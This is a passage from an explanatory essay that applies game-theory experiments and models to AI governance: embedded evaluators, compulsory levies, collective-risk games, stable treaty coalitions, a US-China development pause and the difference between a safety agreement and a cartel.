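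The White House accord provides for inspection but has no common fund and no fines, even for a lab that refuses to take part. In the Vienna experiment, one type of fund could, unlike the accord, fine people who contributed nothing to the common good, but it excused those who didn't pay into the fund itself. Students who joined it paid in less than 5% of the time.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators can see more than an ordinary auditor, but like an auditor, they can't punish the company. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because the government requires banks to let supervisors work inside them, and the threat of severe fines makes banks listen. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforce rules on the companies, and he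 cites its former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could do so more aggressively.

Defenders of the evaluators can reply that disclosure is itself a penalty, because a damning report could drive away customers and recruits, help plaintiffs and lower the share price. Dismissing the evaluators would also look suspicious. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a publicly traded company, because investors can sue if it misleads them about its safety practices.

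How much disclosure hurts a lab depends on what the lab is competing for. In the short version of the race game, exposure hardly hurt a careless developer, because the developer still kept the prize. In the long version, where developers depend on regular revenue, exposure could make carelessness unprofitable. A lab that expects to win a decisive lead within two years may therefore accept the bad publicity.

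Disclosure also mainly punishes labs that let inspectors in. If Anthropic's evaluators publish an embarrassing finding while a rival has no evaluators, customers may conclude that the rival is safer. Disclosure shares this weakness with a fund that excuses people who don't pay. Large customers, insurers or governments could correct it by refusing to deal with labs that have no independent evaluators.

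### Who controls the institution

Labs have an incentive to gain control over the decisions of any institution strong enough to punish them. Sigmund and colleagues left out the question of who would oversee the institution, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded bribery. The experiments therefore show that people will pay for an honest institution, but they don't test whether it would stay honest.

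Money is one way a lab can capture its evaluators. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that would gain $320,000 a year by moving to the lab, and a harsh report could put the job offer at risk. Paying evaluators as much as the labs' own staff would remove that temptation, but if the lab provides the money, the evaluators depend on it directly. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk.

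A common fund could break this link. If every lab paid a compulsory levy and the fund assigned evaluators by lot, no lab could choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, a small sum for companies valued at more than a trillion dollars. Congress did something similar after Enron's collapse by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, although companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The board inspects auditors, can fine them, and gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies.

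Salaries would be a small part of the burden on a lab, which would worry more about delays and leaked secrets. If the total burden offset 40% of the gain from cooperation, the Copenhagen votes suggest that labs would resist the institution even if it worked.

Legal powers don't prevent capture on their own. American bank examiners had desks inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of those banks still took ruinous risks. AI evaluators also come from a small community in which they, their friends and their future employers may all know one another. Barring evaluators from joining a lab for two years after inspecting it would help, but would also make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

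Another option, which Kapelko favors, is to let the broker's participants vote on its fees, its grants and who may join, or delegate their votes to experts. Public accounts would make abuses easier to spot. But the labs would be voting on the tax they pay, and all of them would prefer a lower one. They could also agree on entry requirements that only established companies can meet. Giving most of the votes to people with no stake in a lab would reduce both risks, though the labs might then refuse to join.

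## Agreements among a few states and labs

A lab may refuse to join an institution it dislikes, and nobody can force the United States or China to join one. A voluntary agreement therefore lasts only if its members would rather stay than leave. Fear of a shared disaster might give them a reason to stay.

### Six players and a shared target

In 2008 Milinski and colleagues tested this with the collective-risk game. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all their remaining money.

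| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects to keep if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at a 10% risk of loss are unsurprising, because those students did better by keeping their money. At 90%, every group had a strong reason to succeed, yet half failed. Most of those groups missed the target by a small margin, so they contributed nearly the full amount and probably lost the rest of their money anyway.

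At 90% the game is a stag hunt with six players. If the other five pay €100 between them, the sixth does best to pay the missing €20, but if they pay nothing, the sixth can't reach the target alone. Talking should help in such a game. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that in a later version, letting players announce how much they meant to pay greatly improved their chances of reaching the target. An intermediate target halfway through the game also helped a little.

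### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Unlike these students, the players in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) did not know exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid a loss. Each of the ten players could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

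| What the players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

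Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but not when they were uncertain only about the size of the disaster. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 135 chips, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it, plus the €0.05 return, so nobody gains by giving a €1 chip. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the group, uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

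How much uncertainty is too much? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

loss / (cost of an expensive chip − its return to the giver),

which is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They then tested ranges on both sides of that line:

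| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Better information can arrive too late or be too vague to help. Hurlstone and colleagues told six-player groups that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then gave some groups a warning halfway through the game that narrowed the range. Contributions rose significantly when the new range was $108–132, but not when it was $84–156. With the $108–132 warning, 7 of 10 groups reached $120, compared with 3 of 10 that received no warning, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.18). Only two of the groups with the $108–132 warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe.

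Nobody knows, even to within 10%, what level of AI capability is dangerous. Executives could therefore agree that losing control of AI would be terrible, sign a statement saying so, and still each build slightly more capable systems. Safety tests would help most by narrowing down the level at which the danger begins, rather than by adding to the evidence that it exists.

Still, under the formula, the tolerable range grows with the loss. If each player stood to lose €150, cooperation could survive a range of 158 chips. A government that thinks an AI disaster would be vastly worse than a delay might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty. But the experiments didn't test such stakes, and it would also remain an equilibrium for everyone to be careless.

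Governments could also choose a line themselves, such as a specific hacking ability at which training must stop. Everyone would know where the line was, but crossing it would not necessarily cause a disaster, so the agreement would need another way to stop members from doing so.

### Why stable agreements are often small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) gives an example with five countries. Each can give up 4 units for a measure that provides 3 units to every country, including itself. Members choose together what is best for the group, while outsiders contribute nothing.

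| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

If all five countries have signed, one can leave and earn 12 instead of 11. A second can then leave and earn 9 instead of 8, and a third can earn 6 instead of 5. The last two stay and keep paying, because if either left, the other would stop paying and both would earn nothing. The other three continue to free ride, since any one of them would earn 5 instead of 6 by rejoining.

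An agreement can be larger when it achieves less. If the measure costs more but has the same benefits, the results are:

| Cost to each member | Stable number of members | Total gain from the stable agreement | Total gain if all five joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A member stays in an agreement only if its departure would make the rest stop cooperating. Every member is needed when cooperation is barely worthwhile, but when the gains are large, the rest would continue without any one member, so it can safely leave. Repeating the game doesn't remove this limit, because members who still benefit from cooperating won't carry out a threat to stop.

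According to Kolstad's *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011), the stable coalition in such games has about 1/β members, where β is what a contributor gets back from each unit it contributes. In the four-player money game from the first section, β is 0.4, so three players would sign and the fourth would free ride.

The result depends partly on the countries being identical. Finus and McGinty (2015) found that differences in costs and benefits can help an agreement succeed. The countries that gain most can then compensate those that gain least. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. Canada and Japan gave up the most, and the countries where the seals bred gave them a share of the pelts in return. Each party could search the others' ships, and any party could end the whole treaty after an unresolved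 violation. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* counts the treaty as a success.

In Barrett's model, two countries can always cooperate fully, which is encouraging for the United States and China. The five American labs would be less likely to do so without their government. The model also overstates both groups' chances of cooperating, because it assumes that an outsider only benefits from the members' efforts, while a lab or country outside an AI agreement can also take the lead.

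### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Members of an agreement can make staying outside it more expensive. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that climate agreements without penalties attract only members that do very little, while small trade penalties on outsiders can sustain a large coalition that does much more.

Barrett's example shows why a small penalty can be enough to make countries join. A country that joins gives up 4 and gets 3 back, so it loses 1 by joining. If the members impose a penalty of more than 1 on every outsider, all five countries join and each gains 11. Two countries would gain by cooperating even if no others joined, so they could start the club.

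The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that had not signed. It may have been an easy case for cooperation. An American estimate cited by FAO put the gain to the United States from acting alone at $1,373 billion and the cost at $21 billion. The trade ban mattered more for countries with less to gain, and it stopped production from moving to them.

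For AI, the penalty would probably have to be large. In the race game with a 50% chance of disaster, a developer whose rival is careful earns 25.2 more by being careless than by being careful. That gain is about half of what each earns when both are careful, so a tariff of a few per cent would not deter carelessness. Access to advanced chips might be valuable enough if the club sold them freely to any country that admitted inspectors, which the current American export controls do not allow.

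A technical standard can also attract more countries if it becomes more useful as others adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg note that a treaty on oil tankers worked this way. If most large markets accepted the same safety certificate for AI models, a developer that wanted to sell there would have a reason to earn it.

### Several local institutions or one global one

A club needs someone to run it and impose its penalties. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) modelled a population whose members play the collective-risk game in small groups. Some players contribute and also pay for an institution that fines those who don't contribute. Each group can have its own institution, or a single one can cover everybody. Local institutions produced widespread cooperation, especially when players thought the risk was low, while a global institution helped only slightly.

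Local institutions are easier to start than a global one. Suppose 100 players form groups of four, and an institution can impose fines once a quarter of the players it covers pay for it. A local institution covering one group needs only one player to pay. A global institution covering all 100 needs 25 to pay at the same time, and if fewer do, they get nothing for their money.

But each group in the model faces its own disaster, which it can avoid by reaching its own target. An AI accident could spread across borders, so the American labs could run an excellent inspectorate and still suffer from an accident in China. For a global problem such as climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that dividing all the world's countries into smaller negotiating groups does not help, but that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would, even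 if they ended up with two or three separate treaties.

For AI, this suggests a few institutions that together cover every lab that could build a dangerous system. American and Chinese regulators could each inspect the labs in their own country, and a treaty could let each country check the other's work. Countries without such labs would not need to sign at first.

### Labs at home, rivals abroad

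Political scientists call this kind of bargaining a two-level game, because a government needs terms that its rival and its own companies and voters will all accept. An agreement with China has to be self-enforcing, but a domestic one doesn't, because the US government can make all five American labs obey a law.

The foreign race limits how long the domestic agreement can last. Amodei's rule, described earlier, is that American labs can delay by no more than their lead over China. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that they could delay for longer, because a follower learns partly from the leader's discoveries and has less to learn as it catches up. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

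(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is its speed from its own research.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower closes a tenth of it each month by learning from the leader, and its own research adds 2.5 units a month. The follower then advances 12.5 units a month and is eight months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 16 months to catch up, compared with eight if all of its progress came from its own research.

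In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. Gan chose the 81% figure, which nobody has measured, to fit a forecasting group's judgement that catching up would take about 12 months, so the example is not independent evidence for the extra six months.

The same model gives these chances of a global catastrophe:

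| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a one-sided pause of the same length. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can continue past the point when the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader. These figures assume that full-speed development by the leader alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes developing its system. If the other country's project remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

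Labs that coordinate to slow down at home can lose their lead to a foreign rival. Without a rival, Gan's coordinated labs would devote only 0.06% of their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If they followed the same policy with a rival, they would lose the lead after about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps them ahead is 2.5%, which results in a global risk of 57%. A domestic limit should therefore depend on what foreign labs are doing.

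Enforcement at home also affects what a government can promise abroad. If one American lab secretly broke a joint pause, China might not care whether the US government had approved it. Each government would need to show that it controlled its own labs, which is much harder than reporting accidents over the existing hotline.

### When states would prefer a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically useful work. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause and prioritise safety. They assume that if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

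A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each state C. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it prefers to pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

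| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in a stag hunt, and a moratorium depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. It takes less fear of catastrophe to make a state pause if it expects to share in its rival's success or is unsure whether racing would bring victory.

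The problem changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty. If C is 2, the leader pauses even if its rival races. The rival races because that is its only good chance of winning. Once C exceeds about 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other. The weaker state is therefore the one that has to be persuaded of the danger.

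Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, citing opinion polls, international summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The evidence is mixed at best, since Trump revoked that order. Fear of losing to a rival may also have grown, which would counteract that concern.

The moratorium in this model is also unusually attractive. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is perfectly safe, so two states that both pause are in a slower race with no danger. A real moratorium might end with neither state having superintelligence, or with safety problems still unsolved, and governments would find either outcome less appealing.

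### How long a pause can hold

Even if two states prefer to pause, each may be tempted to restart in secret. In Gan's model, this temptation can grow while neither side's AI improves, because both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A secret project that starts later has more computing power, so it catches up faster and leaves the other side less time to respond.

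The example gives each country these payoffs:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Advances secretly and isn't caught in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the other side discovers a secret project in time, it restarts its own research, and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore unattractive if

2.5 ≥ (chance of discovery) × 1.0 + (chance of success) × 3.2,

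which requires at least a 32% chance of discovery. When the other side has less time in which to discover the project, it needs more intensive monitoring to reach 32%. A country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, the difference between pausing together and racing.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
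| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Detecting a breach is still possible at that point, but it costs more than the agreement is worth. This differs from the problem of hidden models at rival firms, where the length of the delay stayed fixed. Changing Gan's assumptions gives:

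| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

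Countries that are nearly equal have the most trouble agreeing to pause, because neither has much time to respond if the other breaks the agreement. Matching each other's safety research helps by making the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it.

These dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. They also change a lot if the game uses the catastrophe risks from the rest of the model. When racing has an 80% chance of ending in disaster, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The rival therefore has no reason to believe the threat to restart it, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research eventually lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

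The 32% chance of discovery may also be too low for a cautious government. Although it removes the average gain from cheating, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring six times as intensive, which neither country would pay for at Gan's prices.

Gan compares the result with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Five years is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these examples. Plan A includes chip counts and data centre inspections, which could make monitoring cheaper. A limit on new chips would help more, because the time a secret project needs shrinks only while computing power grows. If neither country added computing power, a follower that needed 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would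 still need 12 months at the end.

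## Where the models mislead

### Six labs and two governments

Suppose the United States and China each have three frontier labs, and officials want to know which ties among the six would help them cooperate on safety. They could tie every lab to every other or arrange the labs in a ring. They could also give each country one hub with two partners and link the two hubs. The formulas and settings from earlier sections give these results:

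| Network | Ties | Benefit-cost ratio at which cooperation spreads by copying | Total contributions that the fear of detection sustains | Value of a partner's work at which all can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tied | 15 | None is high enough | 37.5 | Above 0.2 |
| Ring | 6 | Above 4 | 15.8 | Above 0.5 |
| Two linked hubs | 5 | Above 3.3 | 14.0 | Above 0.5 |

An official who relied on network reciprocity would choose the linked hubs, which use only five of the 15 possible ties. The hub simulations support the same choice, because the linked hubs are the most unequal of the three networks. An official who cared about detection would instead tie all six labs together, so that each learned of a breach after one step. An official who relied on the benefits matrix would also tie them all together, provided that every tie carried useful findings.

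### Four kinds of tie

Much of this conflict arises because each model uses one network for several activities. In the simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, the same links determine whom a developer competes with and whom it can copy. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that most two-player models on networks make this assumption.

Each lab competes with, observes, shares with and copies different sets of labs. All six compete whether or not officials want them to, and any lab can copy a success it reads about in the news, so officials can mainly influence who observes whom and who shares with whom.

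Having few partners protects cooperators only if they help and copy the same few labs. When labs share in a ring but can copy anyone, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The formula by Allen and colleagues gives the same result for any sharing network in which all six labs have the same number of partners. The result is also the same if labs share with everyone but copy only their neighbours in a ring.

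The hub simulations depend on unequal competition, which these labs don't have. How often players interact also matters. Maciejewski and colleagues found that when interaction is frequent, equal and unequal networks support cooperation almost equally well.

A hub can still help if it can refuse to deal. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and another accepts or rejects the offer. When the experimenters gave the most connections to responders who cared most about fairness, the proposers around them made fairer offers. A cloud company that turned away careless labs would be in a similar position, though it would have to care more about safety than about lost sales.

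If we ignore copying, fast detection and the sharing of benefits both favour many ties. But relying on the two governments to pass on news can still reduce contributions. Suppose labs observe others in their own country directly, but news of a breach reaches foreign labs only through both governments, which takes three steps. If each step halves the weight of the punishment, total contributions fall from 37.5 to 11.3, less than in the ring. If each step reduces it by only a tenth, they fall from 121.5 to 95.4. Fast reporting between governments can therefore make up for most of the missing ties.

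Some of the conflict is real, because labs that publish every finding cannot withhold findings from a lab that breaks its promises, though they can still withhold computing power or technical help. Observation also has a drawback, since an evaluator who can see a breach can usually also see which lab is ahead.

### Planning instead of copying

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) had each simulated player choose whatever would have earned it most against its neighbours' previous moves, instead of copying another player. When half the players started as cooperators, the type of network made almost no difference to the outcome. That is unsurprising in a prisoner's dilemma, where hurrying always earns a player more than cooperating.

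The main exception was the stag hunt on a grid, where clusters could raise or lower cooperation depending on how many players cooperated at the start.

Planning could also help the six labs in the stag hunt. Suppose the three American labs are careful, the three Chinese labs hurry, and being careful is the better choice only when more than half of a lab's rivals are careful. Each American lab has two careful rivals out of five, so it prefers to hurry. Each Chinese lab has three, so it prefers to be careful. All six end up hurrying if an American lab switches first, and careful if a Chinese lab does. Executives who could think one step further would hold their position and invite the other side to switch.

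Foresight therefore weakens the results on network reciprocity and hubs, and strengthens the case for announcements, promises and inspection. The experiments with people support the same conclusion, because participants mostly ignored their neighbours' earnings. For example, the moody conditional cooperators in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* cooperate again after cooperating with a probability of 38% if no neighbour cooperated and 100% if all did. After defecting, they cooperate with a probability of 15% if no neighbour cooperated and 5% if all did.

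People in the race experiment also seem to have followed success much less closely than the simulated developers did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to their players' choices. The best fit set the influence of payoffs at 0.01, whereas Cimpeanu and colleagues set it at 1. The two games use different payoffs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

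Network reciprocity may not need imitation. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulates players who learn from their own results. With two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one, as the Yale students had. They did not when the benefit was only twice the cost. The simulation supports the experimental result but is less relevant to labs, whose strategists can work out, without trying it, that defection would have a higher payoff.

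### A race run once

Evolutionary models also assume that labs have time to copy one another and to retaliate. If the first lab to automate AI research keeps its lead permanently, the losers have no later race in which to copy the winner, and retaliation comes too late, as it did in the short version of the race game. Both mechanisms then support less cooperation than they do in the models.

Firms can still show restraint in a one-time race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that beyond some level of capability, continuing can be too dangerous to be worthwhile even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm can therefore stop at that point, knowing that its rival will see it stop and then stop too, out of self-interest. With six labs, the last one still racing would stop for its own sake, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

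How far the labs go before stopping depends on the reward for being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms split a market. If their relative capability doesn't affect their market shares, both stop at a capability of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If it has a moderate effect, both continue to about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8. A government that made the market less winner-takes-all could therefore reduce the danger even in a single race. But the example assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both keep earning money afterwards.

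Labs release new models every few months, and each release gives rivals something to copy. This is a reasonable defence of using evolutionary models to study routine practices such as publishing safety tests, but a much weaker one for a decision to deploy a system that could end the competition.

When labs have no time to learn, their first choices may matter more. In the race experiment, people who made an unsafe choice in the first round were more likely to make unsafe choices later, although this link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

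### Ties that labs choose

Most of the models hold the network fixed, but a lab can dismiss its evaluators or leave an agreement. Wolitzky showed that a player may gain by becoming harder to watch. Here is how large that temptation is among six labs, if each step again halves the weight of the punishment:

| Who observes whom | A lab that hides earns | A lab that doesn't hide earns |
|---|---|---|
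| Everyone observes everyone | – | 6.25 |
| One lab hides from four of its five observers | 7.84 | 5.4 to 5.9 |
| Every lab keeps only two observers, in a ring | 5.48 | – |

A lab gains 1.59 by hiding from most of its rivals, but all six labs are worse off if they all cut back to a ring. Deciding whether to be observed can therefore be another prisoner's dilemma. The complete network sustains the most cooperation only if something stops labs from leaving it.

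Choice has the opposite effect on sharing, as Rand and colleagues found when they let players drop defectors.

Labs could protect observation by sharing technical help only with labs that admit evaluators. A lab would no longer benefit from hiding if losing that help lowered its payoff by more than 1.59. A government could also require its own labs to admit evaluators, but neither government can require this of the other's labs.

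### Many people in one lab

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The two men were describing a stag hunt, but Google and Anthropic may not share their preferences, since directors, investors and staff also have some influence.

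Suppose a lab's five directors put the probability that carelessness ends in disaster for the lab at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the lab acts on the middle estimate. At 0.6, the lab is in the race game's prisoner's dilemma, so no assurance about its rival would make it careful. If a new director who believes 0.9 replaces the one who believes 0.5, the middle estimate rises to 0.9. The lab would then be careful if it were only 17% sure that its rival would be, though one resignation could reverse the change.

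This makes a lab's promises less reliable than a single player's promises in a model, and favours agreements that evaluators check often. It may also make breaches easier to detect, because a secret training run needs engineers, some of whom may object or talk, whereas a student in an experiment can defect without anyone else knowing in advance.

The experiments don't show how a board would act with its company at stake instead of a £2 prize. They still have some relevance to AI developers, because a few executives make the most important decisions, and executives also get angry, imitate and return favours. Teams were also tested, and they behaved more efficiently than individuals when voting on sanctions.

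### Payoffs nobody has measured

The directors' estimates vary so widely because nobody has measured the probability of disaster, on which the race game's results depend.

The effect of a pause also depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that only developing new technology is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that existing systems remain dangerous until safety work catches up. If two labs stop 0.2 units above the safety threshold, and the threshold rises by 0.5 units per unit of time, safety work needs 0.4 units of time to catch up. At a hazard rate of 0.9, the chance of a disaster during that wait is about 30%, compared with zero if only development is dangerous. A government planning a pause would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth, because it might have to restrict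 existing models as well as stop new training.

Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that modelling is useful precisely because data are scarce. Models can show which policies would work under many different assumptions. Some of Fudenberg and Koh's results, such as the benefit of faster safety progress, don't depend on the exact numbers. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they took account of the harm a disaster would do to society.

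The numerical cutoffs are much less useful. A regulator who read that careless development becomes a problem above a probability of 0.34 could not tell whether a real lab was above or below that cutoff.

### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to compete less, usually so they can charge more. It is easiest to maintain when it has few members and they can quickly see one another's actions and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. The same conditions help labs keep a promise to be careful.

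In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, profit grows faster with a firm's own capability (α = 2) than it shrinks with its rival's (β = 1). Both firms therefore earn more when both advance, and only the danger gives them a reason to slow down. This assumption could fail if competition passed most of the benefit of better models on to customers. The table shows each firm's profits when there is no danger at all, first with the original numbers and then with β raised to 2.5:

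| What both firms do | β = 1 | β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop improving | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Improve slowly | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Race | 0.50 | 0.29 |

With β at 2.5, the firms would prefer to stop improving their products even though nothing is dangerous. A firm that secretly raced forever would earn 1.0, so the agreement would collapse without monitoring. If the other firms detected the breach immediately and raced in response, the cheating firm would earn only 0.29. Embedded evaluators would then protect a cartel, and the model would leave out the customers who lost better or cheaper products.

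Based on their hub simulations, Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest making networks more unequal to ease the race, but among real labs this could mean helping one company dominate the others.

Officials could begin by asking whether the labs would still want the agreement if there were no danger. In the table, they would if β were 2.5 but not if it were 1. Evidence on prices and profit margins would help answer this. Share prices might not, because when Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, investors may have been expecting fewer accidents or just less competition.

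An agreement that raises the labs' profits can still prevent a disaster, so the next check is whether it benefits people outside the labs. If a joint delay costs customers $5 billion and an accident would cost the public $1 trillion, the delay has to lower the chance of an accident by more than half a percentage point to benefit them overall. Higher profits for the labs shouldn't count in its favour.

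Because nobody can estimate that reduction precisely, the terms of the agreement matter. Felstead identifies three antitrust concerns about cooperation between labs: limits on output, the division of markets and the exchange of information. An agreement aimed at safety can avoid most of what makes these harmful:

| | Aimed at safety | More like a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on output | Cover models that fail a published danger test, and end once the fault is fixed | Cover all new models, with no condition for ending |
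| Markets | Labs compete freely for customers | Labs divide customers or countries among themselves |
| Information | An evaluator reports breaches | Labs exchange prices, costs and release plans |
| Newcomers | Any lab that passes the same test can join | Existing members decide who may enter |

The two governments could create a cartel themselves. If American and Chinese labs agreed to stay out of each other's home markets, all six would face less competition and might feel less pressure to hurry. But the agreement would not require the labs to make their models safer, and customers in both countries would have fewer models to choose from.

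### Which findings apply to labs

| Finding | Does it carry over? | Why, or with what change |
|---|---|---|
| Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain | Yes | It holds across a wide range of payoffs |
| Containment depends mostly on the least careful lab | Yes | It follows from how accidents happen, whatever motivates the labs |
| Uncertainty about where danger begins undermines agreements | Yes | Labs know less about the threshold than the players did |
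| Faster detection supports restraint | With changes | It can undermine a joint stop when trust is low, and it can also protect a cartel |
| Sharing findings can benefit every lab | With changes | Labs should share warnings widely but can make other help conditional |
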